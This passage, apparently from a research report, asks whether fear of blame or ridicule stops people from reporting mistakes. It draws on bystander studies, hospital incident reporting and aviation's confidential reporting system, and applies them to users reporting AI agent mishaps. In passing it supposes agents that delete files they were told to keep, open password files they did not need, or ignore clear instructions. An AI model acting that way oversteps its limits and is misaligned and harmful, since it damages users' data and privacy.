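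Bystanders do better outside the laboratory. Skeptoid, a podcast about popular misconceptions, describes a study of video recordings of real public conflicts in three places. At least one bystander stepped in about 90% of the time, and this was most likely where the most people were present. This need not contradict the experiment. Each person in a crowd of 30 may be less likely to act than they would be alone, but the crowd can still be more likely than a lone bystander to include someone who acts. Similarly, somebody is more likely to report a common fault in an agent than a rare one.

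The students risked raising a false alarm, while someone who reports a deleted folder has to admit a real loss. The experiment therefore fits best when a user sees something ambiguous, such as an agent that opens a file of passwords it didn't need and then carries on normally. If nobody else on the forum has mentioned this, the user may decide that it is how the product works. Grace thinks groups usually get past this stage by talking. Someone mentions a concern lightly, others respond, and the concern grows or fades depending on what they say. One ally can make a large difference, as in Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, where participants found it much easier to give the right answer after one other person had given it. If Grace is right, replies to the first person who mentions an odd event matter more than replies to people who report it much later.

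### When a pile-on wins sympathy

In *The Paradox of Viral Outrage* (2018), Takuya Sawaoka and Benoît Monin found that mass criticism can make people think worse of the critics. Across six studies, 3,377 people saw racist, sexist or unpatriotic posts with angry replies, and gave their impression of one of the people who had replied. They thought worse of that person when the same reply appeared among many similar ones, because the large number of rebukes made them feel more sympathy for the person who had written the offensive post.

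If readers can pity somebody who posted something racist, they can presumably pity somebody who forgot to make a backup. A developer facing 1,400 replies may have more sympathisers than are visible in the thread, and anyone who adds another joke about backups may look like a bully. Additional insults may therefore not keep lowering the victim's standing.

Sympathy may not restore people's willingness to report mishaps, though. The participants told the researchers how they felt, but readers of a thread often keep their sympathy to themselves, and few of the comments on Crane's post took his side. Readers who think the critics have gone too far could also become less willing to post, because they want to avoid the same treatment. Sawaoka and Monin did not ask participants whether they would still share something embarrassing of their own. Because sympathy grew with the number of rebukes, someone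 who gets two rude replies on a small forum can expect little of it.

### Shame and reporting in computer security

Companies have long depended on employees to report mistakes such as opening a malicious attachment. For *Shame in Cyber Security* (2021), Karen Renaud, Rosalind Searle and Marc Dupuis asked people who had accidentally caused a security incident how they had felt and what their employer had done. Many had felt guilt and shame. Some employers eased those feelings, but others made them worse, which did lasting harm to the employees' wellbeing and to relationships at work.

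These people had made real mistakes with a computer that others knew about, so they resemble users of agents more closely than the students in the smoke experiment do. But the study relies on memory, and the employers' responses weren't randomly assigned. An employer that humiliates people after an incident is probably unpleasant in other ways too. The accounts are good evidence that shaming hurts, but much weaker evidence of how many later incidents went unreported because of it.

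In *Phishing in Organizations*, Daniele Lain and colleagues sent simulated phishing emails, which imitate messages that try to steal passwords, to more than 14,000 employees of one company over 15 months. They also added a button to the company's email program for reporting suspicious messages. Employees kept using it throughout the study, and their reports were good enough for the company to detect new phishing campaigns quickly. The training commonly given to employees who fall for a simulated attack did not make them more resistant to later ones.

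However, reporting a suspicious email makes an employee look alert, while reporting an agent's mishap may make them look careless. Using the button was also private and took one click. A fairer comparison would be with employees who had already typed their password into a fake page and then had to decide whether to tell anyone. The study shows that people will keep reporting when it is easy and makes them look good. It did not compare employees whose company punished them for a mistake with employees whose company supported them, and neither did Renaud and her colleagues.

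### The experiment that is needed

A direct test would have to create mishaps so that the researchers knew how many there were. They could recruit several hundred people who already use agents and pay them to use one to sort a folder of documents on a rented computer. Partway through, the agent would delete a file that the instructions told it to keep. The file would be recoverable, so nobody would lose anything, and the researchers would explain the deception at the end.

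Before starting, each participant would read a discussion of somebody else's mishap. Every version would contain the same facts and the same advice about backups. One version would add nothing, another would add mocking comments, and a third would add comments thanking the person for the warning. Comparing the mocking version with the plain one would separate the effect of ridicule from that of criticism, which real threads mix together. The researchers would also randomly assign whether each participant could report the deletion on a public forum or privately to the vendor. If mockery reduced only the public reports, fear of ridicule would be the likely cause. If it reduced both equally, participants might have concluded that such mishaps were the user's own fault and not worth reporting.

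The number of participants an experiment needs depends heavily on how many people report when nobody mocks them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 30%, at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment would need about 350 people per group. To detect a fall from 10% to 8%, it would need about 3,200 per group. A task in which people report readily would therefore need far fewer participants, but it would be less like ordinary life, where most small mishaps probably go unmentioned.

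The agent's log would show which participants had turned off the approval prompts, so the researchers could check whether reading the mockery made people more likely to leave this out of their reports. They could also invite everyone back a week later for a second task and record who copied the folder before starting, to test the critics' best argument, that harsh comments make other users careful. Mockery might lead to more backups but fewer reports, and measuring both would show vendors and forum moderators the size of that trade-off.

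## Hospitals: studies of error reporting and fear of blame

Nobody knows what share of agent mishaps people report, because nobody knows how many happen. Hospitals can partly measure this share for patient harm, because a patient's chart records drugs, tests and symptoms whether or not anyone files an incident report. Investigators can count the harm they find in the charts and check how much of it staff reported. Researchers have also spent decades asking nurses and doctors why they don't report mistakes.

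### Better-led units with more recorded errors

Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, expected hospital units with better leadership and working relationships to have fewer drug errors. She studied eight randomly selected units in two teaching hospitals. For six months, medical investigators working independently of her looked for drug errors by reading charts every day, visiting the units and collecting confidential written reports. She also sent a survey about the units to 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists, and 159 replied.

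The investigators recorded between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient days, and recorded more in the units that staff rated more highly. The correlation between a unit's error rate and how well its nurse manager coached people was 0.74, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings match exactly. The error rate's correlations with ratings of the unit's performance and working relationships were almost the same.

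Edmondson argued that a recorded error rate depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them. If a manager treats mistakes harshly, staff hide them and the unit's record looks clean. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the survey answers, observed all eight units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. That ranking closely matched the ranking by error rate, except for one unit. The manager of the most open unit thought it essential not to punish people for mistakes. On the most authoritarian unit, a nurse whose error had hurt a patient said her manager had made her feel "on trial".

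The best evidence for this explanation comes from comparing errors by how the investigators learned of them. For errors they knew about only from voluntary reports, the correlation with coaching was 0.79. For errors they also found in the charts, it was 0.31, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with eight units. If the better-led units had made more errors, the charts should have shown it too. But eight units is a very small sample, and answers to the survey's most direct question about fear, whether people held mistakes against you, correlated only weakly with the error rate (0.44). Edmondson also acknowledges that she couldn't separate the errors people made from the errors that came to light.

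She later called the quality she had found psychological safety, a team's shared belief that its members can admit a mistake, ask a question or disagree without being punished or humiliated. According to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, she considers it a property of small groups, typically of four to 20 people, because it differs between wards of the same hospital. A hospital's official policy on mistakes may therefore matter less than the nurse manager on duty.

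Later research doesn't always show the same pattern. *Psychological safety and patient safety*, a 2025 review, found a significant link between the two in only five of nine studies, and all five came with complications. *Nurses' safety attitudes and their impact on patient outcomes in acute‐care hospitals* cites a study by Hofmann and Mark in which units with a better safety culture recorded fewer medication errors, the opposite of Edmondson's result. Both results could be right, because a good manager may prevent some errors and make staff more willing to report others. A low count can therefore mean that staff make few errors or that they are afraid to report them. For example, a unit that makes 20 errors and reports 15 will look worse than one that makes 30 and reports six.

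### How much harm staff report

The Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services measured under-reporting directly in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (HHS OIG, 2012). Reviewers examined the records of 780 randomly chosen patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, who had left hospital in October 2008. Doctors identified 302 events in which care had harmed a patient. The Inspector General then asked the hospitals whether anyone had reported each event and received answers about 293. Staff had reported 40 of these (14%), and only two of the 18 events that led to death or permanent disability.

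Hospital administrators, not the staff themselves, explained the missing reports, and they did not mention fear. They thought staff had not seen 62% of all the events as reportable, for instance because nobody had made a visible error, the harm was an expected side effect, or it was slight. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually did report, and the administrators suspected that people had been short of time or had assumed a colleague would file the report.

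The types of event that staff reported support the administrators' account. Staff had reported every patient fall in the sample, but only one of 17 events involving catheters, such as infections. A nurse could easily expect as much blame for a fall as for an infection, so fear doesn't explain the difference well. Hospitals often train staff to report falls, and a fall is easy to recognise.

If the administrators were right, fear could account for less than a third of the missing reports, even if it was the reason for every unreported event in the 25%. But they were guessing at other people's motives about two years later, and a nurse who has hidden a mistake is unlikely to have told the risk manager that she was afraid. Staff may also have recognised some of the events in the 62%. The figures show that confusion about what to report is very common, but they don't rule out fear as another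 common reason.

The Inspector General's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (July 2025) repeated the study with patients discharged in October 2018. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* gives the detailed figures.

| | 2012 report | 2025 report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm events with answers from hospitals | 293 | 266 |
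| What counted as capturing an event | An entry in an incident reporting system | An entry there or in another surveillance system |
| Captured | 14% | 35% |
| Not captured | 86% | 49% |
| Unclear | None | 16% |

TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* treats the fall in the share of events hospitals failed to capture, from 86% to 49%, as an improvement. It probably is, but it doesn't show that staff became more willing to report. Hospitals captured 94 events, most often through a review of medical records (54%) or real-time monitoring of patients (40%), neither of which depends on someone admitting a mistake.

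The explanations for missed events had hardly changed. Staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm, and could not distinguish another 20% from the patient's underlying illness. In 16% of cases, the hospital did not normally record that kind of event. Hospitals thought their systems should have caught only 8% of the missed events. The Inspector General found that hospitals often used narrow definitions of harm, and recommended that federal agencies agree on a common one.

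Mark Graban, a consultant who advises hospitals, argues in Lean Blog's *Hospitals Still Miss Half of Patient Harm Events* (2026) that the findings point to futility more than fear. People who expect nothing to change stop reporting, even when it is safe. They had some reason to expect this. Of 48 captured events with enough information to judge, hospitals had investigated 17 and made improvements after 11. In the earlier decision rule, futility means a low p, the chance that a report leads to a fix. But neither fear nor futility explains the largest group of missed events, because staff didn't recognise those events as harm and so never considered whether to report them.

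### What staff say about fear, time and feedback

Surveys of staff can detect worries that administrators don't know about. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a US government body, runs the main American survey of hospital staff on patient safety. *Surveys on Patient Safety Culture (SOPS) Hospital Survey 2.0* (Tyler, Yalden and Fan, 2024) presents the latest results, from 445 hospitals. *AHRQ hospital safety culture report shows high teamwork scores*, a summary by the nursing leadership organisation AONL, puts the number of respondents at 284,036. More than 80% said staff worked together as an effective team, but only 64% gave favourable answers about whether their hospital treated people fairly after mistakes and tried to learn from them. AHRQ notes in *SOPS Hospital Database* that hospitals choose whether to submit their results and that those taking part do not represent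 all American hospitals. Hospitals with the worst relations between managers and staff are probably less likely to volunteer, so the figure for all American hospitals may be lower than 64%.

Just under half of staff in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) answered its annual staff survey in autumn 2025, according to NHS Providers' *NHS Staff Survey results 2025*. Patient Safety Learning, a charity, reported that about 86% of respondents said their organisation encouraged them to report errors, near misses and incidents, but 41% did not agree that it treated the people involved fairly. The 41% includes people who had no view either way, so it overstates how many expected unfair treatment. Both figures have barely changed in four years.

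Other answers to the same survey suggest that doubt that raising concerns will lead to action is more common than fear of raising them. While 71% said they would feel secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice, only 55% were confident that their organisation would address them. 39% did not agree that staff heard about changes made after a report. These answers describe expectations and don't show how many people kept quiet about an error they had made.

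Reviews disagree about which barrier to reporting matters most. Hamed and Konstantinidis (2022), in *Barriers to incident reporting among nurses*, combined findings from qualitative studies and found that fear of negative consequences was the most common barrier. *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* (2025) groups the barriers under organisational culture (including fear of penalties), lack of time, and the limits of the reporting software. A 2026 review of 44 studies, *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists*, found that lack of knowledge and training was the main barrier in every profession. Fear and workload also appeared, often in the same studies.

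The type of report may explain part of the disagreement. A drug can cause a bad reaction even when everyone has done their job properly, so a doctor who reports one usually isn't admitting fault. Fear of blame should matter more when the person reporting has made a mistake. Hospital error reports would then be closer to reports from a user who kept no backup, and drug reaction reports closer to those from a user whose agent ignored a clear instruction.

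Reviewers also usually base these rankings on how many studies mention a barrier, rather than how many reports it prevents. If lack of time stopped half of all reports and fear stopped one in 50, a study that mentioned both would still count once for each. The barriers are also hard to separate. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, another review, describes a survey of 251 nurses in seven Iranian hospitals. About half had experienced an error, and 71% had not reported it. They worried about blame, demotion and financial penalties, but also complained that nobody had trained them to report, defined an error clearly or given them feedback.

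Time looks more important when researchers ask about the daily routine. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From*, a 2025 review of English practice, covers focus groups in which 52 staff at a mental health and community trust called time the biggest barrier. They resented copying information from other records into the form. In *Beyond the report* (2026), maternity staff complained about complex forms and login problems. One midwife had filled in "quite a lot" of reports, often with recommendations, and couldn't recall ever getting a response, a problem a hospital could fix without changing anyone's attitude to blame.

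### Two prosecutions

RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, reported her own fatal mistake. On 26 December 2017 she went to get Versed, a sedative, for Charlene Murphey, a patient about to have a scan. Fortune (2022) recounts that she couldn't find it in the automated medication cabinet and overrode the system, which her attorney described as fairly common practice at the time. She took out vecuronium, which paralyses muscles, and injected it. Murphey could not breathe and died.

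Vaught had missed several chances to notice the mistake. According to GoodRx, vecuronium is a powder that has to be mixed with liquid before use, whereas Versed is already a liquid. She also didn't stay to monitor Murphey after the injection, although the hospital had no identified protocol for monitoring patients in that department.

Vaught told her manager immediately. The hospital fired her eight days later, according to Dekeseredy, Haggerty and colleagues (2024), in *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe*. Later in 2018 an anonymous whistleblower contacted the federal agency that runs Medicare, which led to an investigation, and prosecutors then charged her, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Patient Safety Leaders Respond to Prosecution of Medication Error*. In March 2022 a jury acquitted her of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent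 homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. She lost her nursing licence and received three years' probation. *Criminalization of Human Error and a Guilty Verdict*, an article from the patient-safety organisation ECRI, called the conviction a "travesty of justice".

Dekeseredy and colleagues interviewed eight nurses at one American teaching hospital between May and July 2022. All eight thought publicity about medical errors might affect how promptly nurses reported them, and one expected nurses to be reluctant to report even minor errors. Some said managers had disciplined or threatened them over small mistakes that nobody would have noticed if the nurses hadn't admitted them. They also described changes unrelated to reporting, such as refusing spoken orders from doctors or taking more care with overrides. Gabe Wardi, a critical care doctor in San Diego, told Fortune that a "sizeable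 percentage of nurses" had changed how they practised.

Someone who favours prosecution would hope for extra care with overrides, and that care may have prevented some errors. Refusing spoken orders is harder to judge, because the nurses said it could delay a patient's treatment.

This evidence concerns fear and intentions, and it comes from people who answered a poster or whose colleagues recruited them. Paradiso (2022), in *Rebuilding trust in just culture*, writes that even before the verdict, nurses feared being blamed for failures of the system. Dekeseredy and colleagues cite a survey that the Washington State Nurses Association conducted shortly after a nurse who had made a fatal dosing error took her own life in 2011. Half of the nurses surveyed thought that an error would be held against them, and nearly a third were hesitant to report one.

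People's accounts of their own reporting can also differ greatly from the records. Soon after prosecutors charged Vaught, a speaker asked a room of clinicians whether they had been involved in a near miss or a harmful event, and every hand went up. When she asked who had reported it, she estimated that 90% of the hands stayed up, according to the Institute for Healthcare Improvement. The Inspector General had found reports for only 14% of events. The two figures don't strictly conflict, since anyone who had reported a single event in a long career could keep a hand up. Few people would also want to lower theirs in front of colleagues.

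No known study shows whether the number of reports fell after Vaught's conviction. A fair test would need to compare hospitals where the threat of prosecution differed, and a Kentucky law may make that possible. In March 2024 the state gave healthcare workers immunity from criminal liability for unintentional harm. Researchers could compare reporting in Kentucky and neighbouring states before and after the law, if they had an independent measure of errors, such as chart reviews.

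In the British case, Jack Adcock, a six-year-old boy, died of sepsis at Leicester Royal Infirmary in 2011. Hadiza Bawa-Garba, the trainee paediatrician in charge of his care that day, had recently returned from maternity leave and was covering for absent colleagues. A computer failure delayed test results, and she missed signs of how ill he was. A jury convicted her of gross negligence manslaughter in 2015, and she received a suspended prison sentence. A tribunal later suspended her from practice for a year, but the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, went to the High Court to have her struck off. It won in January 2018 but lost on appeal that August.

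Many British doctors were especially alarmed because they believed prosecutors had used Bawa-Garba's own written reflections against her. Trainees write these reflections to learn from their cases. The Medical Protection Society, which had supported her defence, said her electronic portfolio was not part of the evidence before the jury. By then, doctors were already saying in public that they would write less frankly or stop writing reflections. Their reaction shows that a threat can change what people intend to write even when they are mistaken about the details.

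Incident reports to the national database for England, however, continued to rise in 2018 and 2019, to around two million a year. That rules out a general collapse in reporting, but nurses file far more reports than doctors, so doctors could have become much more cautious without the total falling. Reflections are also separate from incident reports, and nobody counted how many honest reflections doctors did not write.

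### Where a just culture draws the line

Hospitals have tried to reassure staff by promising a just culture, a policy of sparing honest mistakes while still punishing recklessness. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, developed a widely used version that sorts conduct into three kinds and gives each a different response:

| Conduct | Example | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human error, an unintended slip | A nurse picks up the wrong vial from a crowded shelf | Console the person and fix the shelf |
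| At-risk behaviour, a habit whose danger the person no longer sees or believes is justified | A nurse skips a barcode scan because the scanner often fails | Coach the person and remove the reason for the shortcut |
| Reckless behaviour, a conscious choice to ignore a serious and unjustified danger | A surgeon operates while drunk | Discipline the person |

The response is supposed to depend on the conduct, not the outcome. A nurse who skips the scan should get the same coaching whether the patient is unharmed or dies. Safety managers often also apply a substitution test, in which they ask whether a similarly trained colleague would have done the same thing in the same situation. If most would have, punishing one person will not remove the danger.

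The policy still requires people to be careful. Nuffield Trust's *Safety culture in the NHS* (2025) describes a good safety culture as one in which staff are accountable for being capable and conscientious but not for failures of the system. That distinction is useful when a fault clearly belongs to either the person or the system. In Vaught's case, picking the wrong vial was an error, and overriding the cabinet looks like an at-risk habit that the hospital tolerated. Her failure to notice that the drug was a powder instead of the expected liquid is harder to classify. Her supporters see it as part of the same error, while her critics say she ignored a warning that any nurse should have heeded.

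Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, objects that the line between an honest mistake and an unacceptable one doesn't exist until someone draws it, so the important question is who gets to do so. That person may have something to protect. A manager who decides that a nurse was reckless doesn't have to explain why the ward was understaffed. The person deciding usually also knows how the case ended, and Lea and colleagues found that this can make the judgment harsher.

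Vaught's case also shows that a hospital's just culture policy can't protect a nurse from criminal conviction. Just culture reserves punishment for reckless conduct. The jury acquitted Vaught of reckless homicide but still convicted her of negligence, as Tennessee law allows. A nurse deciding whether to report an error has to consider everyone who might later judge her conduct, including her manager, the licensing board and a prosecutor.

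But refusing to draw a line would be worse for patients. A family whose relative has died reasonably wants to know that someone will stop a dangerous doctor from treating others. Colleagues want that too, and they may be less willing to report small errors if they think the hospital ignores large ones. Dekker's alternative, which he calls restorative, begins by asking who was hurt, what they need, and whose job it is to meet that need. It holds people to account by asking them to explain what happened and help put it right, but someone must still decide what to do with a doctor who refuses.

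### Attempts to raise reporting

In *Evaluation of an intervention aimed at improving voluntary incident reporting in hospitals* (2007), Sue Evans and colleagues tested a package of changes in 20 hospital units in South Australia. Staff in ten of the units received intensive education about reporting, a one-page form, a call centre as an alternative, the option of staying anonymous, and better feedback about what happened to their reports. The other ten units carried on as before.

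Inpatient units with the package gained about 60 more reports per 10,000 days of patient care than units that carried on as before, and emergency departments with it gained about 40 more per 10,000 visits. Emergency department doctors, who had reported almost nothing, began to report more. Staff sent in 1,005 one-page forms but made only 264 reports through the call centre, so a simple paper form seems to have suited them better than a conversation.

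This is better evidence than a survey because the researchers counted actual reports and had a comparison group. However, they did not assign units to the two groups at random, so the units may have differed in other ways. The changes were also introduced together, so the effects of the shorter form, the education, the anonymity and the feedback can't be separated. Anonymous reports increased, which fits the idea that some people had been afraid to give their names, but the increase may also have come from the shorter form being quicker to fill in. Such gains can fade once people stop checking the reports and replying to them.

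In 2016 Mersey Care, an NHS trust that provides mental health and community services around Liverpool, adopted a "just and learning culture" based on Dekker's restorative approach. After an incident, managers were to ask what had happened and who needed support before considering discipline. Kaur, de Boer and colleagues (2019), in *Restorative Just Culture*, found that suspensions and dismissals fell afterwards and that staff reported more adverse events. They also estimated that the trust saved about £2.5 million.

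Those results are in the direction Edmondson's work would predict, but the study had no comparison trust, Mersey Care was taking over other services during those years, and NHS reporting was rising nationally. Dekker co-wrote the study, so an evaluation by someone less attached to the idea would be more convincing. Reassuringly, fewer suspensions did not lead to fewer reports, as they might have if people had been reporting only because they feared discipline.

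Denmark's Patient Safety Act, which took effect in 2004, required hospital staff to report adverse events to a national system and barred employers, health authorities and courts from punishing anyone for reporting. Aviation already had confidential reporting systems with similar protections. The Danish law did not give staff immunity for the error itself. If a patient complained, the authorities could investigate through a separate process, without using the report. This separation partly answers the objection about drawing a line between errors that deserve punishment and those that don't, because the people who read reports to learn from them never have to make that decision.

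Denmark's system received roughly 6,000 reports in its first year and far more later, which shows that a country can run a protected reporting system that people use. The counts don't show how many of those people would have kept quiet without the protection. The same law created the national system and the duty to report, so there was no earlier count to compare with the first year's, and later totals grew partly because Denmark extended the system beyond hospitals in 2010.

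### Reports as accusations

Staff sometimes use an incident report to get a colleague into trouble. In the NHS, where many hospitals have used reporting software called Datix, people talk about "Datixing" someone, and may say it as a threat. For *Nature of Blame in Patient Safety Incident Reports* (2017), Jennifer Cooper and colleagues read 2,148 reports from family practice in England and Wales. The writer blamed another person in 36% of the reports and accepted personal responsibility in only 2%.

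A report that blames someone else can be well meant. A pharmacist who spots a dangerous prescription has to name the doctor who wrote it so that it can be corrected, and people rarely notice their own slips. But the fear of such reports can spread to reporting in general. Many of the mental health staff in the English focus groups believed that incident reports were mainly for establishing how a mistake had happened so that someone could take the blame. In *Beyond the report*, maternity staff were less open because the system recorded their names, particularly when a report concerned a colleague's behaviour. A nurse who thinks of a report as an accusation may avoid writing one even about a faulty pump, in case the person who last used it is blamed.

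This complicates Edmondson's lesson about counts. A ward with many reports might be one where people discuss their mistakes freely, or one where two shifts are feuding. The total could rise even as people become less honest about their own errors, because it also includes reports about colleagues. Hospital managers could tell the two kinds of ward apart by looking at how many people report their own errors and whether those people report again.

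Anonymity protects a junior nurse who reports a senior doctor, but it also protects someone with a grudge. Vaught's signed report of her own error led to her firing, and the anonymous tip started the process that ended in her conviction. A nurse who knew only those facts might reasonably conclude that reporting other people is safer than reporting herself.

### Humiliation at work and mockery by strangers

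Nearly all of this research concerns sanctions and blame at work, and very little concerns mockery by strangers. Nurses did argue online about Vaught's case, but the eight nurses Dekeseredy and colleagues interviewed talked mostly about job loss, lawsuits and hospitals that would not support them.

The punitive units Edmondson studied are a closer parallel to ridicule. Harvard Magazine quotes a nurse from one of them who had made an error: "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad." A hospital could abolish every formal penalty and still treat people like that, and a nurse who had been treated that way once would have good reason not to report her next mistake.

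*The mediating role of power distance and fear of negative evaluation*, a 2026 survey of 705 doctors and nurses at five Istanbul hospitals, asked them directly about their worry that other people would think badly of them. More than half had witnessed a medical error in the past year, but only 4.5% had a positive attitude toward reporting errors. Doctors usually have more authority than nurses but were more afraid of making a bad impression, so high status evidently doesn't remove the fear and may give people more to lose. The survey measured attitudes and did not count actual reports.

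A colleague's contempt probably hurts more than a stranger's, because a nurse may need that colleague's help on every shift for years. If so, online ridicule should suppress fewer reports than a harsh manager does. But hospital staff also have stronger reasons to report, because they have a professional duty to do so, a form to do it on, and patients who could be hurt if they don't. Someone whose AI agent has deleted a folder on their home computer usually has none of these, so a much weaker fear might keep them quiet.

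## Aviation and rail: reporting before and after legal protection

Governments have changed the legal protection for pilots, air traffic controllers and railway workers who report mistakes several times. If fear stops people from reporting, reports should rise when protection begins and fall when it ends. Comparing counts from before and after these changes is the closest thing to a natural experiment on whether fear reduces reporting, although governments usually changed other things at the same time.

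### The crash of TWA Flight 514

The best-known protected system, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), grew out of the crash of TWA Flight 514 on 1 December 1974. The aircraft was approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in cloud. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that the crew misunderstood an air traffic control clearance and descended to 1,800 feet before reaching the part of the approach where that altitude applied. The aircraft hit a mountain in northern Virginia, killing all 92 people on board.

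Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. *Secret is safe*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), identifies the airline as United. United had reported the incident, but the FAA said it didn't know what to do with the information.

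The first crew spoke up and their colleagues benefited, so fear had little to do with the missed warning. Immunity from punishment would have changed nothing, but a place to send the warning and someone to publish it might have saved Flight 514. ASRS's founders were also solving this simpler problem, though people often cite the system as proof that immunity works.

### Immunity from a distrusted regulator, 1968 to 1975

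The FAA had already tried immunity on a smaller scale. For its *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968), it invited pilots and controllers to report every time two aircraft came dangerously close. The agency believed that many people kept quiet because they feared punishment, so it promised not to act against anyone involved in a reported near miss, even if the report revealed a violation.

At the same time, people became able to ask the FAA in writing to keep their names and reports from the public, and they could use a new postage-free form. Controllers also stopped asking pilots over the radio whether they meant to file an official report, so pilots had to raise the matter themselves. This last change might have lowered the number of reports while the others raised it.

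Eisenbraun writes in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1980) that the FAA revoked the immunity after about a year, that reports then fell dramatically, and that the agency gave up the scheme because so few came in. This account is too shaky to be strong evidence that people stop reporting when they lose protection. The FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969) extended the immunity to the end of 1971, so it was still in force two years after it began. Eisenbraun also gives no counts and relies on testimony from a 1979 congressional hearing at which aviation groups were defending immunity. Reports may well have fallen, but it is uncertain when and by how much.

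The programme also caused resentment, because many people who had supplied information believed that the FAA had manipulated or omitted some of it. When the agency opened a broader reporting programme in spring 1975, most aviation organisations opposed it. A writer in a pilots' magazine compared the FAA to police officers who might punish citizens for cooperating.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975) drew few reports despite its generous terms. If anyone reported a violation within five days, the FAA would waive discipline for everyone involved, except in cases of crime, accidents, recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. It also promised to conceal names on request, as far as the law allowed.

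### The move to NASA in 1976

NASA had no power to punish pilots, and its researchers in California were already studying human error in flying. The FAA asked it to act as an "honest broker" between the regulator and the people it regulated. From 15 April 1976, reports went to NASA instead of the FAA (FAA, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, 1976). The program kept the five-day deadline, the waiver for everyone involved and most of the exclusions. Reports rose about tenfold, according to Eisenbraun. NASA received 1,464 in the first quarter.

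This comparison is more informative than the one for near-midair collisions because the immunity hardly changed. The FAA had already offered it for a year with little result, and the main difference was who received the reports.

NASA also began removing names from every report without waiting for a request, and there was a new form. Pilot and controller organisations agreed to recommend the system to their members after the FAA accepted some small changes, such as keeping airline names out of the database. NASA's neutrality alone therefore can't explain the tenfold rise, but neither can a new legal immunity. An AI vendor that promises not to blame its users could meet the same disbelief as the FAA did, although vendors can't suspend anyone's licence.

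### How NASA handles a report

The procedure has kept the same outline since 1976:

1. The reporter describes what happened and why. On the original form, a detachable strip holds the person's name, address and telephone number.
2. NASA staff screen the report. They send reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes. The FAA gets a copy. In these cases alone, the reporter's name leaves NASA.
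3. An analyst with aviation experience reads the report and may telephone the reporter for more detail. In 1979, analysts wanted to call back about 16% of reporters and reached roughly 70% of those.
4. The analyst deletes anything that could identify the reporter. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it as proof of filing. In the public database, a real airport may become "Airport ZZZ".
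5. Staff enter the report in the database and study it alongside others. If it describes a hazard that somebody could fix, they may send an alert to the organisation responsible. They also publish selected accounts in a monthly newsletter.

NASA keeps the reporter's name long enough to telephone with questions, then removes it, so it has no name to reveal later. This largely avoids having to choose between questioning reporters and protecting them. In 1979 NASA aimed to remove identities within 72 hours, and by then it had received more than 17,000 reports without a breach of confidentiality.

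One report from those years came from a pilot flying visually toward Las Vegas on a moonless night. A controller cleared him to descend to 3,500 feet at his own discretion and later gave him a heading. Worried about the mountains, the pilot asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before he learned it was 4,800 feet. After landing, he was told that avoiding the ground had been his responsibility. But his was the second report of controllers sending pilots into that area at 3,500 feet. NASA told the FAA, which changed its procedures. An online forum would probably have told the pilot, correctly, that checking the terrain was his job, and might have missed the dangerous procedure.

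James Kramer, a NASA official, told Congress that people often described mistakes to ASRS that they would not even mention to others. Some of that silence may come from fear that word would reach the FAA, but some probably comes from embarrassment. Confidentiality protects people from both, so ASRS is relevant to ridicule, but it is impossible to tell from the system's success which fear mattered more.

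### What immunity covers

ASRS gives pilots two legal protections. First, the FAA may not use a report to punish the person who wrote it, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. The second protection applies when the FAA learns of a violation in another way, for instance from a controller who saw it. The FAA can still investigate and record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if the violation was not deliberate and did not involve a crime or an accident. To qualify, the pilot must also prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days, and must not have a recent earlier violation.

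The second protection was originally much wider. If anybody reported an incident in time, the FAA waived discipline for everyone involved. In March 1979 Langhorne Bond, who ran the FAA, proposed abolishing that waiver while keeping the first protection. He argued that the waiver let people escape punishment even when others had watched them break the rules. In 1976 and 1977 the FAA completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots, but by Bond's account the waiver blocked another 116. One airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation.

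Congressman John Burton, whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, blamed the agency for much of this. In about 28% of the halted cases, it had failed to ask NASA within the 45 days allowed whether anyone had filed a report. Burton attributed another 40% to problems with the FAA's equipment or procedures. When ASRS managers checked about 3,300 FAA enquiries, they found matching reports for only 175. In 21 of those cases the waiver did not apply, and FAA staff had apparently not realised they could still act.

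Defenders of the waiver said abuse was rare because only about 3% of the 5,500 reports a year concerned enforcement. The share of people who file partly to protect themselves is probably much higher, because that figure appears to count only reports about incidents the FAA had already asked about. It would leave out a report from a pilot who filed in case somebody had noticed a small slip, when nobody had.

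A pilot who files a report only to save a licence still has to describe what happened, and the description may reveal a hazard such as a confusing chart. The motive may therefore not matter much for finding hazards, but it matters a great deal for interpreting the number of reports, because the total depends partly on how worried pilots are about the FAA. If inspectors became stricter, pilots might send more reports. Fear of ridicule has no such effect on public posts about AI agent mishaps, since posting gives nobody protection from mockery.

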